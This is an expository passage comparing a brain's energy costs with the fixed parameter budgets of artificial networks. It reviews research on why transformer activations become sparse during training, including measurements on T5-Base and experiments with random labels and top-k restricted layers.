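A standard dense layer does the same arithmetic whether or not its neurons are active. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, computing the outputs takes about 2.4 million multiplications per token. When only 2.7% of the neurons are active, about 64,000 multiplications would be enough, but ordinary hardware usually does them all. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because they skip whole blocks of neurons. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) makes the same point about weights. A brain uses energy to maintain each working synapse, whereas a conventional processor carries out every multiplication, however weak the connection.

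Engineers also set the number of parameters before training begins. Training can then use all of them at no extra charge, so it gains nothing by leaving some unused. In symbols, a parameter budget $P_{\max}$ gives the problem

$$\text{minimise error, with } P \le P_{\max},$$

whereas a price on energy gives

$$\text{minimise error} + \lambda \cdot (\text{average energy per input}).$$

A parameter limit does not penalize a network for using every parameter it is allowed. An energy penalty applies to every signal, so training favors keeping a signal only if it lowers the task loss by more than the penalty it adds.

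The usual training loss of a language model contains no energy term. Its developers pay for electricity, and this affects how large a model they build and how long they train it, but the individual training steps don't depend on that cost. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and some researchers also penalize activity, but neither penalty is part of the parameter limit itself.

| | Fixed width or parameter budget | Energy limit in a brain |
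|---|---|---|
| When the cost arises | when engineers choose the network's size | with every signal, plus upkeep |
| Saving when a neuron is silent | none in a standard dense layer | most of the cost of a strong signal |
| Cost of a neuron for a rare feature | same as for a common feature | much lower than for a common feature |
| Likely code for sparse, independent features | shared neurons if width is short | separate neurons if there are enough |

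The brain's closest equivalent to a parameter is a synapse. But a brain continuously uses energy to maintain its synapses and can remove ones it doesn't need, so even this constraint is more like an ongoing penalty on weights than a fixed limit on their number.

### Sparse activity without an energy price

Many transformers have sparse activity even though their training doesn't penalize activity. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2022) measured the share of active neurons in T5-Base, a language model with ReLUs. About 50% were active at the start of training, as expected from random weights, but only 2.7% at the end. Almost every neuron in the first layer was active on some inputs, so the low average was not due to a few neurons being active often while many were never active. Wider layers had a smaller share of active neurons but a larger number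 of them. The later *BitSparse* measurements also found mostly inactive neurons in a much larger model.

Li and colleagues tested whether sparse activity in an image model comes from meaningful labels, patterns in the images, or spare capacity. Fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active when they trained the model with random labels, and the same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels. They also trained a model on an endless supply of random images and labels, so that it could never fit them all. Between 10% and 20% of neurons were then active in some middle layers, still far fewer than at the start of training. Spare capacity and patterns in the data therefore affect how sparse the activity is, but neither fully explains it.

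Li and colleagues suggest that training itself pushes activity down. Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and adds $a_i v_i$ to the output, where $v_i$ is its list of output weights. If $y$ is the correct output and the loss is half the squared error, the loss changes with $a_i$ at the rate

$$|v_i|^2 a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\,a_j - v_i \cdot y.$$

Because the output weights are random and unrelated to the correct answer at the start of training, the last two terms average zero. The first term is positive for every active neuron, so lowering a neuron's activation reduces the loss on average. This happens because an active neuron with random output weights mostly adds noise. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the loss that language models use.

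The proof covers only the start of training, since the output weights soon come to depend on the data. It doesn't explain why activity stays sparse afterward. Szatkowski and colleagues cite another explanation that involves flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss.

These results weaken any argument that infers a shortage of energy from sparse activity alone. The fraction of neurons active in T5-Base falls within the 1% to 16% range that published estimates give as most energy-efficient for a brain, although its training loss did not penalize activity and its hardware saved little when activations were zero. Even when Li and colleagues wrote code to skip some of the unnecessary arithmetic, their largest, 11-billion-parameter model ran only about 10% faster.

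Sparse activity can also have benefits unrelated to energy. Li and colleagues trained an image model in which only the 128 most active of the 3,072 neurons in each layer could pass on their signals. It was about 75% accurate, almost the same as an unrestricted model. When they replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the restricted model was 30.8% accurate and the unrestricted one 25.4%. Sparse codes might also make a brain's learning less sensitive to errors.

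Seeing how representations change when activity is limited more tightly is a better test than comparing the final representations. Cetin and colleagues made their language models sparser by penalizing activations, whereas food restriction made the neurons of Padamsey and colleagues' mice less precise but not sparser.
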